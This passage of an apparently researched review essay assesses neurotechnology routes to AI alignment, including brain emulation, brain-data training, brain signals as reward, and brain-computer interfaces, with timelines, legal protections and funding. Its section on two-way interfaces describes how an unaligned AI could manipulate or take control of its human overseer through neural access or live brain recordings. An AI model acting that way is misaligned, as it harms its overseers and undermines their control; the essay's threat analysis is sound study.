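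An unmodified copy might not be especially trustworthy either. Many people behave badly in ordinary life, and an emulation's life would be very strange. Developers could test it in simulated situations, as they do with AI models, but its internal activity would be harder to interpret than an AI model's, and they would be experimenting on something that may be a person.

The essay also proposes a method that needs no scan, in which developers would train a new model to predict one person's actions with the help of recordings from that person's brain. They would gradually switch to recordings from longer before each action, so that the model had to predict decisions instead of detecting ones already made. Thiergart and Dalrymple considered a similar idea in the 2023 dialogue, and both worried that such a model could match a person in familiar situations but behave quite differently in new ones.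 A scan is safer in this respect because it copies the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

### Whose brain?

A faithful emulation has one person's values, not humanity's. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts this and rejects the idea that "human values" exist as a single thing to align with. That position is less reassuring for anyone who hopes for an AI that serves everybody.

The first volunteers would also be unusual, since they would have to let someone destroy their brain. A commenter on the 2023 dialogue thought such volunteers might be dangerous fanatics. Others pointed out that sane people have taken enormous risks for things they cared about, as when 31 people died on the mountain Nanga Parbat before anyone reached the top. People who were about to die anyway might volunteer too. This seems the most reassuring suggestion, though that group would still be small and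 mostly elderly.

Whoever runs the project would then choose among the volunteers. Skill at alignment research is a sensible criterion if they will only do research, but a poor one if they might end up with a great deal of power. Even a group chosen for careful moral reasoning would probably have a far higher proportion of atheists than the world population. A commenter on the 2025 essay argues that big differences in power have always led to abuse and that uploading would allow bigger ones than ever. A larger and more varied group would help, but at 20,000 chips per person, even a hundred people would need two million.

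### A long pause, or a later role

If a pause in AI development kept everyone from using AGI, emulated researchers wouldn't have to be cheaper than AGI, and chips that would otherwise run AI could run emulations. The main attraction of emulation is that it could copy the best researchers, and Robin Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the most productive humans. A funder could hire 200 good researchers for $40,000 an hour, but would need emulation to get a second copy of the best one.

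The pause has to last until the emulations are ready. Suppose they will take T months, early funding would bring them forward by Δ months, and the pause has a constant risk h of collapsing each month. The funding makes the difference only if the pause would have collapsed in those last Δ months, which has a probability of

e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT).

If Δ is small, this probability is greatest when h = 1/T, where it is about Δ/(eT), with e ≈ 2.72. If governments pause after AGI exists and let it work on emulation, with T = 12 months and Δ = 0.3 months (the nine days from earlier), the probability is at most about 0.9%. It is lower if the pause is more stable, because the pause would probably last until the emulations are ready without the extra nine days, and also if the pause is more fragile, because it would probably collapse long before then.

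The calculation looks quite different if the pause begins before AGI, because there would be no machine to redo the early work. Money spent now could then save years. If emulation takes 20 years and early funding saves five, the probability can reach just over 10%. The field probably spends only tens of millions of dollars a year, so a few hundred million would be a huge increase, but it has too few trained people to use the money quickly. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that partial progress would speed up AI, but that matters less while a pause holds.

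This is the best case for the route, but governments would have to hold the pause for decades. They would also have to allow clusters of 20,000 or more AI chips for emulation while preventing anyone from using them to train AI.

The other possibility is that emulations arrive after AGI and serve as a reference for what people value. Language models already learn a great deal about this from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without subjecting them to a fatal brain scan. But emulations would allow experiments that are impossible on a living person. Researchers could ask an emulated person the same moral question twice, erasing the memory of the first time, and change the order of the arguments to see whether the answer changed. They could also let the person reflect for decades without ageing. At five times human speed, fifty years of reflection would take ten, but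 small errors in how the simulated neurons learn could build up over the full fifty.

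## What dangers could these routes create?

Some of these routes could leave people worse off by speeding up AI more than they help alignment. Brain emulation is the clearest example, because a half-finished emulation could help AI developers long before anyone can copy a person. Neurotechnology could also harm people directly by exposing their thoughts, changing their values or helping governments control them. Most new neurotechnology laws deal only with how companies handle brain recordings.

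### The workshop's test

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* suggests that a technology perhaps shouldn't count as an approach to alignment if it increases AI's capabilities more than it improves alignment. Thiergart and Norman consider the balance between these effects especially uncertain for neurotechnology.

Time is the most convenient common unit for this test. A project helps only if it brings a solution to alignment forward by more months than it brings dangerous AI forward. Nobody can measure either effect in advance, but a result that AI developers can use the next day and alignment researchers need ten years to interpret will probably fail the test.

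A project could try to pass by keeping its results secret. *Distillation* points out that this may not work if other companies are developing the same technology, or if the project needs money from investors who want to use it.

Steven Byrnes distinguishes alignment knowledge that is also needed to build AGI from knowledge that isn't. Somebody will discover the first type before AGI arrives whether or not alignment researchers do, so publishing it early gains them little and leaves them less time before AGI. But developers can build AGI without knowing how to give it a kind reward function, so that knowledge may never appear unless somebody deliberately looks for it.

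### How half an emulation could be worse than none

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts that a faithful emulation of a person would be very helpful, but argues in four steps that a project to build one will do harm by default.

1. Progress will be partial for a long time. Small brains are easier to emulate than large ones, common cells easier than rare ones, and fast electrical signals easier than slow chemical changes.
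2. The parts will be useful to AI developers. A partial emulation need not talk or resemble a person. It could be an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or just the method for making one. If it captures some of what makes brains learn so well, developers can enlarge it and train it.
3. The parts will leak. The project would need many people for many years, and they would publish, change jobs, and show everyone else that the thing can be done. Even a group that tried to copy brains without understanding them would have built the tools for copying a piece of cortex.
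4. Researchers will fill the gaps with machine learning. It is much easier to train a component to do a job well than to make it do the job as a human brain does, so each patch tends to make the system more capable without making it more human. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then drift as its artificial learning rules take over.

Benson-Tilsen therefore expects a project that solves anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem to do harm. Suppose partial results add c percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, a complete emulation removes b points, and the project has a probability p of finishing. It is worth doing only if

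p × b > c.

If b is 10 and c is 1, the project needs more than a 10% chance of finishing before other AI makes it irrelevant. That standard is hard to meet, because Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s.

Researchers could try to avoid the danger by emulating a brain without the slower changes involved in learning. Benson-Tilsen replies that such an emulation would be about as useful as a language model, which we already have. Any emulation powerful enough to help would also contain something that people could misuse.

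The second step is the weakest, because AI developers have taken little from neuroscience so far. Of 20 major ideas in deep learning, only two clearly came from it: the artificial neural network and the convolutional network used for images. Five more have a looser connection, and the other 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models, have no meaningful connection. Individual classifications are debatable, but not enough to change the overall pattern. Benson-Tilsen accepts that little has transferred and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have been able to extract from brains. That explanation is reasonable, but the argument then depends on an untested prediction that more will transfer once they can extract more.

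### About one day

The likely acceleration is easy to estimate roughly. Neuroscience might account for 3% of AI progress. The world spends perhaps $1.5 billion a year on the kinds of neuroscience that deal with how brains compute, so an extra $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's total. It would bring AGI forward by

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days.

Other plausible inputs give between 0.2 and 4 days. The estimate assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more useful to AI than any other dollar in the field. Benson-Tilsen disagrees because he thinks emulation directly targets the useful parts. But even if a dollar spent on emulation were ten times as useful, the loss would be about eight days.

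The average loss is small, but it could come from a small chance of losing several years, which is more worrying. Suppose there is a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience produces an insight that brings AGI five years closer. If spending is $1.5 billion a year, $100 million is about 0.7% of a decade's total, so it would have roughly a 1 in 750 chance of causing that loss. The average is still only 2.4 days, but someone who thinks those five years would decide whether humanity survives could reasonably object to the gamble.

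The benefit is also small. If an AGI did most of the work, the same $100 million would produce the first emulation about nine days sooner, which would matter only if governments had paused AI development.

A pause wouldn't remove the danger of leaks, either. A long pause is hard to maintain partly because people keep finding better algorithms, and research on them needs few chips. Emulation research could become a legal way to look for such algorithms.

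A commenter objected that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are having no trouble improving their models without help from brains. Benson-Tilsen replied that an emulation is worth building only if it can do something that AI can't, so the project that builds it would be the first to put that ability into a computer. This is a good reply, though there are fewer such abilities than there used to be.

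Benson-Tilsen concedes that the argument fails under certain conditions. Partial emulations might be harder to exploit than it assumes, or an emulation without learning might prove easy to build and useful. Another group might also work out the brain's learning algorithms first, without yet having turned them into a dangerous AI, which would leave an emulation project with little to reveal. The last possibility is plausible, because the company Flourish has about $500 million and one of its neuroscientists has described the goal as finding the brain's core algorithm.

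### Mapping the circuits behind motives

Byrnes agrees that an organisation trying to build a true human emulation would probably do harm, but has argued since 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, would help. His argument depends on the distinction between the part of the brain that learns and the steering subsystem, which supplies innate drives.

A wiring map of the cortex records what an animal has learned but reveals little about the rules it learned by. Similar circuits also repeat across the cortex, so a small laboratory can study one piece in detail, and researchers have already published tens of thousands of papers on the cortex. Byrnes therefore thinks a whole-brain map would add little that AI developers couldn't find elsewhere.

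The steering subsystem has a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with a different function. Byrnes estimates that laboratories carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map of the connections between groups wouldn't explain what each one does, but researchers could use it to pick out the groups most likely to matter for compassion.

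Byrnes also thinks the order of discovery matters. If researchers understood the learning part first, developers could build a brain-like AI without knowing how to give it human drives. An emulation made at that stage might be as clever as the original person but lack whatever made that person safe.

Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, propose a five-year, $150 million programme to map five small-mammal brains and publish the results. They chose animals with contrasting social lives: a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (which is territorial) and a naked mole-rat (which lives in cooperative colonies). The first complete mouse map would be ready after two years. In the fourth year, alignment researchers would search the maps for circuits that steer behaviour. Comparing species should help them tell which circuits all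 the animals share and which go with a particular social life.

The budget looks optimistic because it depends on the cost of mapping a brain falling to around $30 million in the near future, whereas Schons expects a first mouse map to cost a few hundred million even with automated proofreading. Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched E11 Bio, and Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing the kind of technology the programme would use, so both have a stake in it. Byrnes also had some part in bringing the essay about.

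The plan could also advance AI capabilities. Marblestone and Payne list energy-efficient computer chips modelled on the brain and training for students in brain-inspired AI among its benefits. These count against the plan under the workshop's test, though they may be good reasons for Congress to fund it.

Benson-Tilsen also objects that people have often accepted speeding up AI a little because they expected a lot of alignment progress in return, that they have been wrong, and that funders couldn't tell beforehand. Benson-Tilsen doubts that research can explain how an intelligent mind keeps its values as it changes itself if the researchers avoid studying intelligence.

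Byrnes has the stronger argument on the cortex specifically, because a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of it is already public and a larger map would still show it at only one moment. The benefit is less certain. Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so maps of vole and mole-rat brains may leave out what matters most. A cautious programme could release maps of the steering regions first and hold back those of the cortex, but it would lose some of the openness that attracts other scientists.

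### Brain-tuning and theories of value

Brain-tuning currently fails the workshop's test, but only narrowly. It made Moussa and Toneva's models somewhat better at processing speech, which is a gain in capabilities, but nobody has shown that it improves a model's values. The gain isn't very worrying, because training on another model's internal activity produced one just as large. Donoso's proposal to use brain recordings to teach models to reason would be more worrying if it worked, because better reasoning helps with almost everything an AI might do.

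Training only on recordings of people making moral judgements could change the result. But a developer would use the same equipment, decoders and training methods to make a model more capable, so the balance between alignment and capability would depend on who used them next.

Theories of value formation do better on this test, because developers can build a capable AI without giving it sympathy. But developers may need to give it curiosity, so a full account of the steering subsystem would include at least one thing they want. Research on how the cortex learns fails the test much more clearly, even when the researchers hope to understand how children acquire morals.

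### Losing mental privacy

The brain data route is intrusive because it aims to record what people never say or do. A recording might carry signs of illness, attraction or political feeling. Volunteers also have to consent to uses that nobody can yet describe, because a decoder built ten years later might extract information that can't be read from the recording today.

Most current decoders need hours of training with a cooperative volunteer, which offers some protection against their use without consent. Progress on brain-tuning weakens that protection, because one of its main achievements is predicting a new person's responses from much less data.

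*Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns more about gradual encroachment than about sudden mind-reading. Employers, insurers or governments might pay or press people to wear brain monitors for safety or productivity, until the practice seemed normal. The essay cites the ethicists Ienca and Andorno, who have proposed rights to mental privacy, mental integrity, cognitive liberty (control over one's own mind) and psychological continuity (remaining the same person).

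Implants with wireless connections add the risk of hacking. An attacker could steal the recordings or, in a device that stimulates the brain, change the stimulation. The essay calls this "brainjacking".

### An interface that works in both directions

The same connection could let an AI influence the person who is supposed to supervise it. niplav argues that an unaligned AI with write access to a nervous system would find it easier to take control of its user, who could then run more copies of it or give it access to factories. Limiting the connection to a few signals might not help enough, because nothing has prepared the brain to resist manipulation of its neurons, whereas people have had a lot of practice at resisting manipulative speech.

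niplav thinks an interface that only reads would avoid this danger, except that the AI would learn about human psychology faster. That exception could matter a good deal. People who are trying to persuade somebody usually have to guess how well they are doing, whereas an AI with live recordings could detect which sentence lowered the listener's suspicion and try more like it. Training an AI to produce a brain response as its reward would give it practice at exactly this.

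Today's implants are far too crude to steer a person's opinions. But the most ambitious forms of enhancement need to stimulate huge numbers of neurons, which might make an enhanced alignment researcher more vulnerable to such manipulation than their colleagues. Engineers could reduce the danger by keeping stimulators off any network that an AI can reach.

An implant could also change its user's values without any hostile AI being involved. Deep brain stimulation can already cause mood changes as a side effect. An implant that increased empathy might make its user too trusting. The user might then be glad of the change, so their approval would be poor evidence that nothing went wrong. A research team could guard against this by recording members' considered views before surgery and leaving some members without implants.

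### Unequal access and durable tyranny

Implants will probably be expensive at first, so patients in rich countries will get them sooner. Unequal access is common in medicine, but here it also matters for alignment. If developers train AI on brain recordings, early users will supply most of the data, and the AI may learn the values of an unrepresentative group. If enhancement works well, people who can afford it will gain an advantage over everyone else.

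The most extreme concern is that brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) could make global totalitarian rule stable. niplav points to a 2020 essay by a writer called Jack, *A New X-Risk Factor: Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which raises this possibility. Dictatorships often fail because they can't tell who is loyal. A regime that could detect disloyalty in people's brains could remove opponents before they organised. If it could also change people's motives, it wouldn't need to remove them.

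This would take devices that are cheap, compulsory and effective on people who resist, and no current device is close to that. But a crude measure of disgust at the leader's portrait might be enough for a regime, without reading exact thoughts. Even an unreliable test could frighten people into obedience if they believed in it. Governments can already learn a great deal from phones and cameras, so brain monitoring would add to existing surveillance.

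The same technology could do some good, for instance by letting governments check each other's honesty about an AI treaty, as Shulman suggested. But a lie detector reliable enough to use on a hostile head of state would also work on dissidents, and governments could much more easily force dissidents to take the test.

### What the law protects

In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court applied the amendment to a commercial EEG headset, ordering the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data that the headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator.

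At least four US states have since added neural data to their privacy laws. Colorado's law took effect in August 2024, California's in January 2025, Montana's in October 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026. Colorado and Connecticut require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. California lets people tell a business to limit certain uses of their neural data, but doesn't require the business to get consent first.

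These laws leave large gaps. Read literally, Colorado's definition covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, which an AI developer would have no reason to do. Colorado and Connecticut also exclude people acting as employees, so their laws offer little protection against employers who collect brain data with headsets. Most people with implanted BCIs are in clinical trials, where medical and research rules usually apply instead of these laws.

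In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It covers issues including mental privacy, manipulation, monitoring at work and affordable access, but it isn't binding.

| Danger | US state laws | Chile's constitution | UNESCO recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies misuse recordings | Covered, with gaps | Covered | Advice only |
| Employers monitor workers | Partly covered | Probably covered | Advice only |
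| Governments monitor citizens | Mostly not covered | Covered while courts stay independent | Advice only |
| An AI influences its overseer | Not covered | Possibly covered, as mental integrity | Advice only |
| Only the rich get access | Not covered | Not covered | Advice only |
| Research speeds up AI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to dealing with influence through an interface. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain interfaces as a possible means. The ban can deter a company from selling such a system, but it can't do much about an AI that learns to manipulate its overseer without its developer noticing.

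None of these measures restricts what scientists may publish about how brains learn. If Benson-Tilsen is right about partial emulations, the only current restraint on such emulations is the judgement of researchers and their funders.

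## Which routes could matter before much more capable AI arrives?

Soft cyborgism, brain signals that help people check an AI's answers, and perhaps training on brain scans are the most likely to matter in time, because they can start with existing equipment. AI systems may be able to take over most AI research between 2027 and the early 2030s. Enhancement and whole brain emulation will almost certainly take longer than that, so they depend on a long pause in AI development. Value formation is a mixed case, because engineers can test its ideas in software long before neuroscientists find the circuits behind them.

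### What the workshop ranked

The January 2023 workshop compared its six routes on four variables. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* gives the definitions participants received.

| Variable | Question | Assumption | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | How long will the hardware, software and methods take to develop? | Neuroscience progresses very well | 1 = fastest, n = slowest |
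| Cost | How expensive is the route? | None | 1 = cheapest, n = most expensive |
| Feasibility | How likely is the approach to work? | Good enough neurotechnology and AI methods already exist | 1 = least, 5 = most |
| Impact | How much would it help alignment? | The approach is certain to succeed, and timing doesn't matter | 1 = worst, 5 = best |

Participants expected the routes they considered slowest and least feasible to help most. Cyborgism was the exception, because they thought it might be slow and hard to achieve but wouldn't do much for alignment even if it succeeded. More expensive routes tended to be less feasible, but cost had no clear relationship with timeline or impact.

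### How much weight can the rankings bear?

These rankings are weak evidence. Participants chose which variable to work on, and each group ranked all the routes on that variable alone. If the sixteen people split evenly between timeline, feasibility and impact, about five produced each ranking. No second group ranked the same variable, so nobody knows how much another five people would have disagreed. The organisers' own quick ranking of cost is even weaker evidence.

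Six routes are also too few to establish a trend. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a route's two ranks and n is the number of routes. With n = 6 this becomes 1 − Σd²/35. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, ρ has to reach about 0.89 in either direction, which means that Σd² can be at most 4. Two rankings could differ by two separate swaps of neighbouring routes, and anything messier would fail the test. Two completely unrelated rankings of six items would show a correlation of 0.6 or stronger, positive or negative, about 24% of the time. The scales add a smaller problem. Feasibility and impact run only to 5, so with six routes at least two had to share a score.

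The slower routes were rated less feasible, which is rather odd because participants were supposed to assume that the hardware already existed. Needing hardware that takes decades to build shouldn't have lowered a route's rating. Perhaps the routes with the hardest engineering also rest on the weakest science, which is plausible for emulation. Or perhaps participants found it difficult to ignore the missing hardware, in which case the two rankings partly measure the same thing.

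Thiergart and Norman observe that the trends agree with commonly held assumptions. This is mild reassurance at best, since people who share those assumptions would produce the same trends even if the assumptions were false.

### From ranks to expected value

The three variables that participants ranked are still the right ones to ask about, because they correspond to the factors of an expected value:

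expected value = P(ready in time) × P(works, if ready) × benefit if it works.

Feasibility corresponds to the second factor and impact to the third. Timeline covers only part of the first, because the chance of being ready in time also depends on when advanced AI arrives. A route that needs eight years has a good chance of being ready if advanced AI is fifteen years away and almost none if it is three. The workshop deliberately did not consider when advanced AI would arrive.

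Multiplying the ranks can mislead, because a rank doesn't record how far apart two routes are. The numbers in this example are invented. The last column is the product of each route's scores on the factors, from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

| Invented route | Ready in time | Works if ready | Benefit | Expected value | Product of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 2 | 0.8 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 |
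| B | 30% | 30% | 10 | 0.9 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| C | 2% | 20% | 100 | 0.4 | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 |

A ranks first, but B has the highest expected value. If C's benefit were 300 instead of 100, every rank would stay the same, but C would have the highest expected value, at 1.2. So the workshop's main finding, that the most valuable routes are the slowest and least feasible, doesn't show which route to fund. That depends on how valuable, slow and feasible each route is, and nobody estimated these quantities.

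Rankings alone can show that one route has lower expected value than another if it ranks lower on all three factors. This may well be true of hard cyborgism, but it isn't true of soft cyborgism, because that already exists. The workshop ranked both under one name.

This formula also leaves out cost and the harm a route might do, such as speeding up AI. A funder would want to subtract the expected harm, then compare routes by what is left per dollar.

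### How long is left?

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours. If that trend continued, the horizon would be about 590 hours, or roughly fifteen working weeks, by March 2028. The number of neurons that researchers can record has historically doubled every 7.4 years, and in that time the AI time horizon would double about 25 times at its current rate.

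The doubling time seems robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the dates by only about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too.

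A bigger doubt is whether these tasks resemble research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months, the time needed for five doublings. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

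Models are also weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research needs a lot of both skills, so human researchers and tools that help them may matter for longer than the headline trend suggests.

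Forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

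METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They infer from METR's estimates that AI has progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Under their own models, so large an effect by November had less than a 4% chance. Updating on such a surprise is reasonable, but since one report moved their forecast so far, another could move it back.

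OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The company admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to an aligned AI that fully runs its own improvement. AI companies' recent forecasting record is fairly good, though they have reasons to exaggerate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months was best read as taking six to 18 months. If OpenAI's 18-month target also takes one to three times as long as planned, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

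Once AI research is automated, AI could improve much faster. Some neurotechnologies could still be useful then, but a new implant or brain map would have to compete with whatever AI had developed in the meantime. For planning purposes, a route should therefore be able to produce something useful by about 2030.

### What slows neurotechnology down

Participants in the workshop agreed that the longer a technology takes to develop relative to AI, the less likely it is to contribute. *Distillation* calls the possibility of late hardware a major risk for the whole field.

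Neuralink shows how long an implant can take to develop. The company was founded in 2016. According to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain-computer implant trial* (2026), it received permission to test in people in May 2023, the first operation took place in January 2024, and a pivotal trial will now follow participants for 24 months after implantation. Even if surgeons operated on every participant in January 2027, the last check-ups would be in January 2029. The company would then still need permission to sell the device, which Silverman points out a successful trial doesn't guarantee. That permission would cover only severely paralysed patients, not healthy researchers.

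China's regulator moved a little sooner, approving an implant in March 2026 from Neuracle, a company then about fifteen years old. Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, describes the implant as the world's first invasive BCI system cleared for clinical use.

Regulators also have to approve small changes, such as the change to Paradromics' driving-distance rule. Shryock (2026), in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*, reports that an August approval lets participants connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without a separate sign-off for each device. These rules exist for good reasons, and the August decision should save the company some time, but software developers can usually make changes like these in an afternoon.

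Collecting data takes years even without surgery. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. If they keep to schedule, the dataset will be complete around the end of 2031. Questions remain about whether the model will be feasible or useful.

AI can shorten the parts of this work that happen on a computer. It can write decoders, trace neurons, search for better electrode designs, analyse results and draft applications to regulators. It can't make a wound heal faster or show within a week that an implant will last two years. Suppose a device needs six years of design and analysis and four years of surgery and follow-up. Even if AI reduced the six years to nothing, the device would still need four. Regulators might eventually accept shorter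 trials if models of the body improve, but trials would first be needed to show that the models' predictions were reliable.

Experiments with headsets and scanners avoid most of the delay because they need no operation, though they still need ethical review and volunteers. The EEG experiment on generated images used about an hour of trials from each of ten people. The brain data route needs more hours per person. Recording 50 hours of moral decisions from each of 20 people would take 1,000 hours of scanning, which one fMRI machine could do in 25 weeks at 40 hours a week. With preparation and analysis, a team that started in early 2027 could reasonably have a result in 2028.

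### The six routes as of late 2026

The dates in this table are rough judgements. "Earliest plausible use" means the earliest date a route could help with real alignment work if things go well, so the actual dates are likely to be later.

| Route | What exists now | Missing step | Earliest plausible use | Dependence on a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain data | Brain-tuned language and speech models, and one small failed test on moral judgement | Evidence that recordings improve a model's conduct | 2028–2029 | Moderate |
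| Brain reward | EEG decoders that detect some errors and dissatisfaction | Evidence that the signal adds something to ratings | 2027 for flagging answers, 2028 or later for training | Low |
| Value formation | A detailed theory and some social circuits in mice | A small AI with the proposed drives, and the compassion circuit itself | 2027–2028 for tests in software, 2030s for the biology | Low for software, high for biology |
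| Enhancement | Small gains on laboratory memory tests, and implants for patients | A device that improves healthy people's reasoning | 2040s | Almost total |
| Cyborgism | Language models in everyday use, and speech implants for patients | Evidence that the pair does better alignment research than the AI alone | Now (soft), late 2030s (hard) | Low (soft), high (hard) |
| Whole brain emulation | Complete wiring maps of worms and flies | Learning rules, a human scan and cheaper computing | Late 2040s, or a year or more after AGI | Almost total |

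Of the routes that record from brains, brain reward could matter soonest, because one version of it needs only simple equipment. A commenter on *Distillation* suggested that a coarse signal of disgust or fear, collected from several people, might be more trustworthy than the ratings that developers now get from other AI models. Simple EEG might be enough, or even a watch that measures how sweat changes the skin's electrical conductance. The commenter noted that researchers could compare such signals with AI ratings using existing technology. The signals may well prove too crude, but the proposal is good because researchers could find that out quickly.

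The software half of value formation could also start immediately. Byrnes's proposed rewards for sympathy and approval could be tested on a learning agent in a simulated world, without a brain scan. A test on a small agent could show that the design fails immediately, but not whether it is safe for a very capable AI. The biological half is slower, because Marblestone and Payne's mapping programme would take five years. If it began in 2027, it would finish around 2032.

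The date for enhancement assumes that something replaces today's electrodes. If they kept improving at their historical rate, the date would be much later. The tools for soft cyborgism already exist, so a pause would help it differently from the other routes, by extending the period in which the human can still contribute to the human-AI pair.

Foresight Institute's report on a 2024 workshop gives a similar view of implants. It describes BCIs and other enhancement inside the living body as "an expensive, time-consuming, and high-risk pathway" to aligning AGI. It describes "prosocial" approaches, based on empathy, as faster and cheaper, and says supporters of low-fidelity emulation claim the same advantages for their approach. Low-fidelity emulation, which doesn't have its own row in the table, could arrive earlier than a faithful emulation but might not have a person's values.

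### One large bet or many small ones?

A funder could put all its money into one expensive route, such as emulation, or spread it over many. Concentrating the money might make the chosen route ready sooner, and early successes could attract further investment from medicine. The danger is that the route fails after the others have gone unfunded. *Distillation* favours exploring widely for now, on the grounds that uncertainty is high and cheap studies can show where larger sums should go.

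A group at Foresight's 2023 emulation workshop proposed a specific rule for doing this. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5* summarises a plan to test several BCI approaches at once and choose between them with an upper confidence bound algorithm. In a standard version, the funder gives each approach i the score

average result of i + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where t is the number of experiments so far and nᵢ is the number on that approach. The next experiment goes to whichever approach has the highest score. Suppose 16 of 20 experiments have tested one approach, with an average result of 0.5, and four have tested another, with an average of 0.3. The scores are about 1.11 and 1.52, so the weaker approach gets the next experiment because people know less about it.

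The group suggested an experiment that would train a generative model on human brain data to stand in for human evaluators during alignment training. It also suggested passing an AI's internal states through a narrow layer, intended to stop the AI from representing anything a human brain couldn't. This restriction might also make the AI less useful, so developers in a race would be tempted to remove the layer.

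The rule works well when experiments are cheap, give results quickly and can be judged on the same scale. EEG studies and small tests of reward functions come reasonably close to this. Emulation doesn't, because its first real result may take twenty years, and a partly finished emulation can't be scored on the same scale as a headset study. Spreading money thinly over the expensive routes could easily produce no results from any of them.

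Funding a variety of routes also protects a funder less than it appears to, because all the routes face the same deadline. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of working if there is time. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If there is also a 60% chance that AI overtakes all of them first, that falls to 26%, and no number of extra projects can raise it above 40%. A funder can respond by choosing quicker projects or paying for work that might lengthen the time available.

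So small investments make sense while AI development continues at close to its present speed. A large investment in emulation or enhancement makes sense mainly as part of a plan that includes a long pause in AI development. A funder who expects no pause should probably spend the money elsewhere, including on alignment research unrelated to brains.

### Who is paying in 2026?

Most of the money comes from investors in medical devices. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion raised by 31 companies that make implants or related devices, including money that investors have promised but not yet paid. Neuralink has raised $1.24 billion of it. Science Corporation, Precision Neuroscience and Merge Labs announced funding rounds in 2026 totaling more than $1.1 billion.

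Governments and universities pay for much of the basic science. The British research agency ARIA runs two neurotechnology programmes, and its *Funded projects* says that one of them aims at tools that are "massively scalable". The US government's BRAIN Initiative still offers grants, though The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that one gave applicants about a month to apply, a deadline that a former recipient called "crazy".

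Funding aimed at AI safety is much smaller. *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* advertises $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology for safe AI and a $1 million prize for low-fidelity emulation. The 2026 rounds of those three companies alone total more than 200 times the annual grants. Foresight Institute's latest call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, typically offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000. It includes whole brain emulation but favours projects that rely mainly on AI and can reach concrete milestones within one to three years. This preference is a sensible response to short timelines, and it suits work on tracing or modelling software much better than scanning a human brain.

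Medical investors will probably keep funding better electrodes and speech decoders without help from alignment funders. They have little reason to test whether a brain signal predicts someone's considered judgement better than a rating does, or to record hundreds of hours of people making moral decisions. At an assumed $500 an hour, 1,000 hours of fMRI would cost $500,000 before salaries. That is trivial next to Neuralink's budget but at least five times a typical Foresight grant. Foresight allows larger grants for the right project, and a decisive test of the brain data route would justify one.
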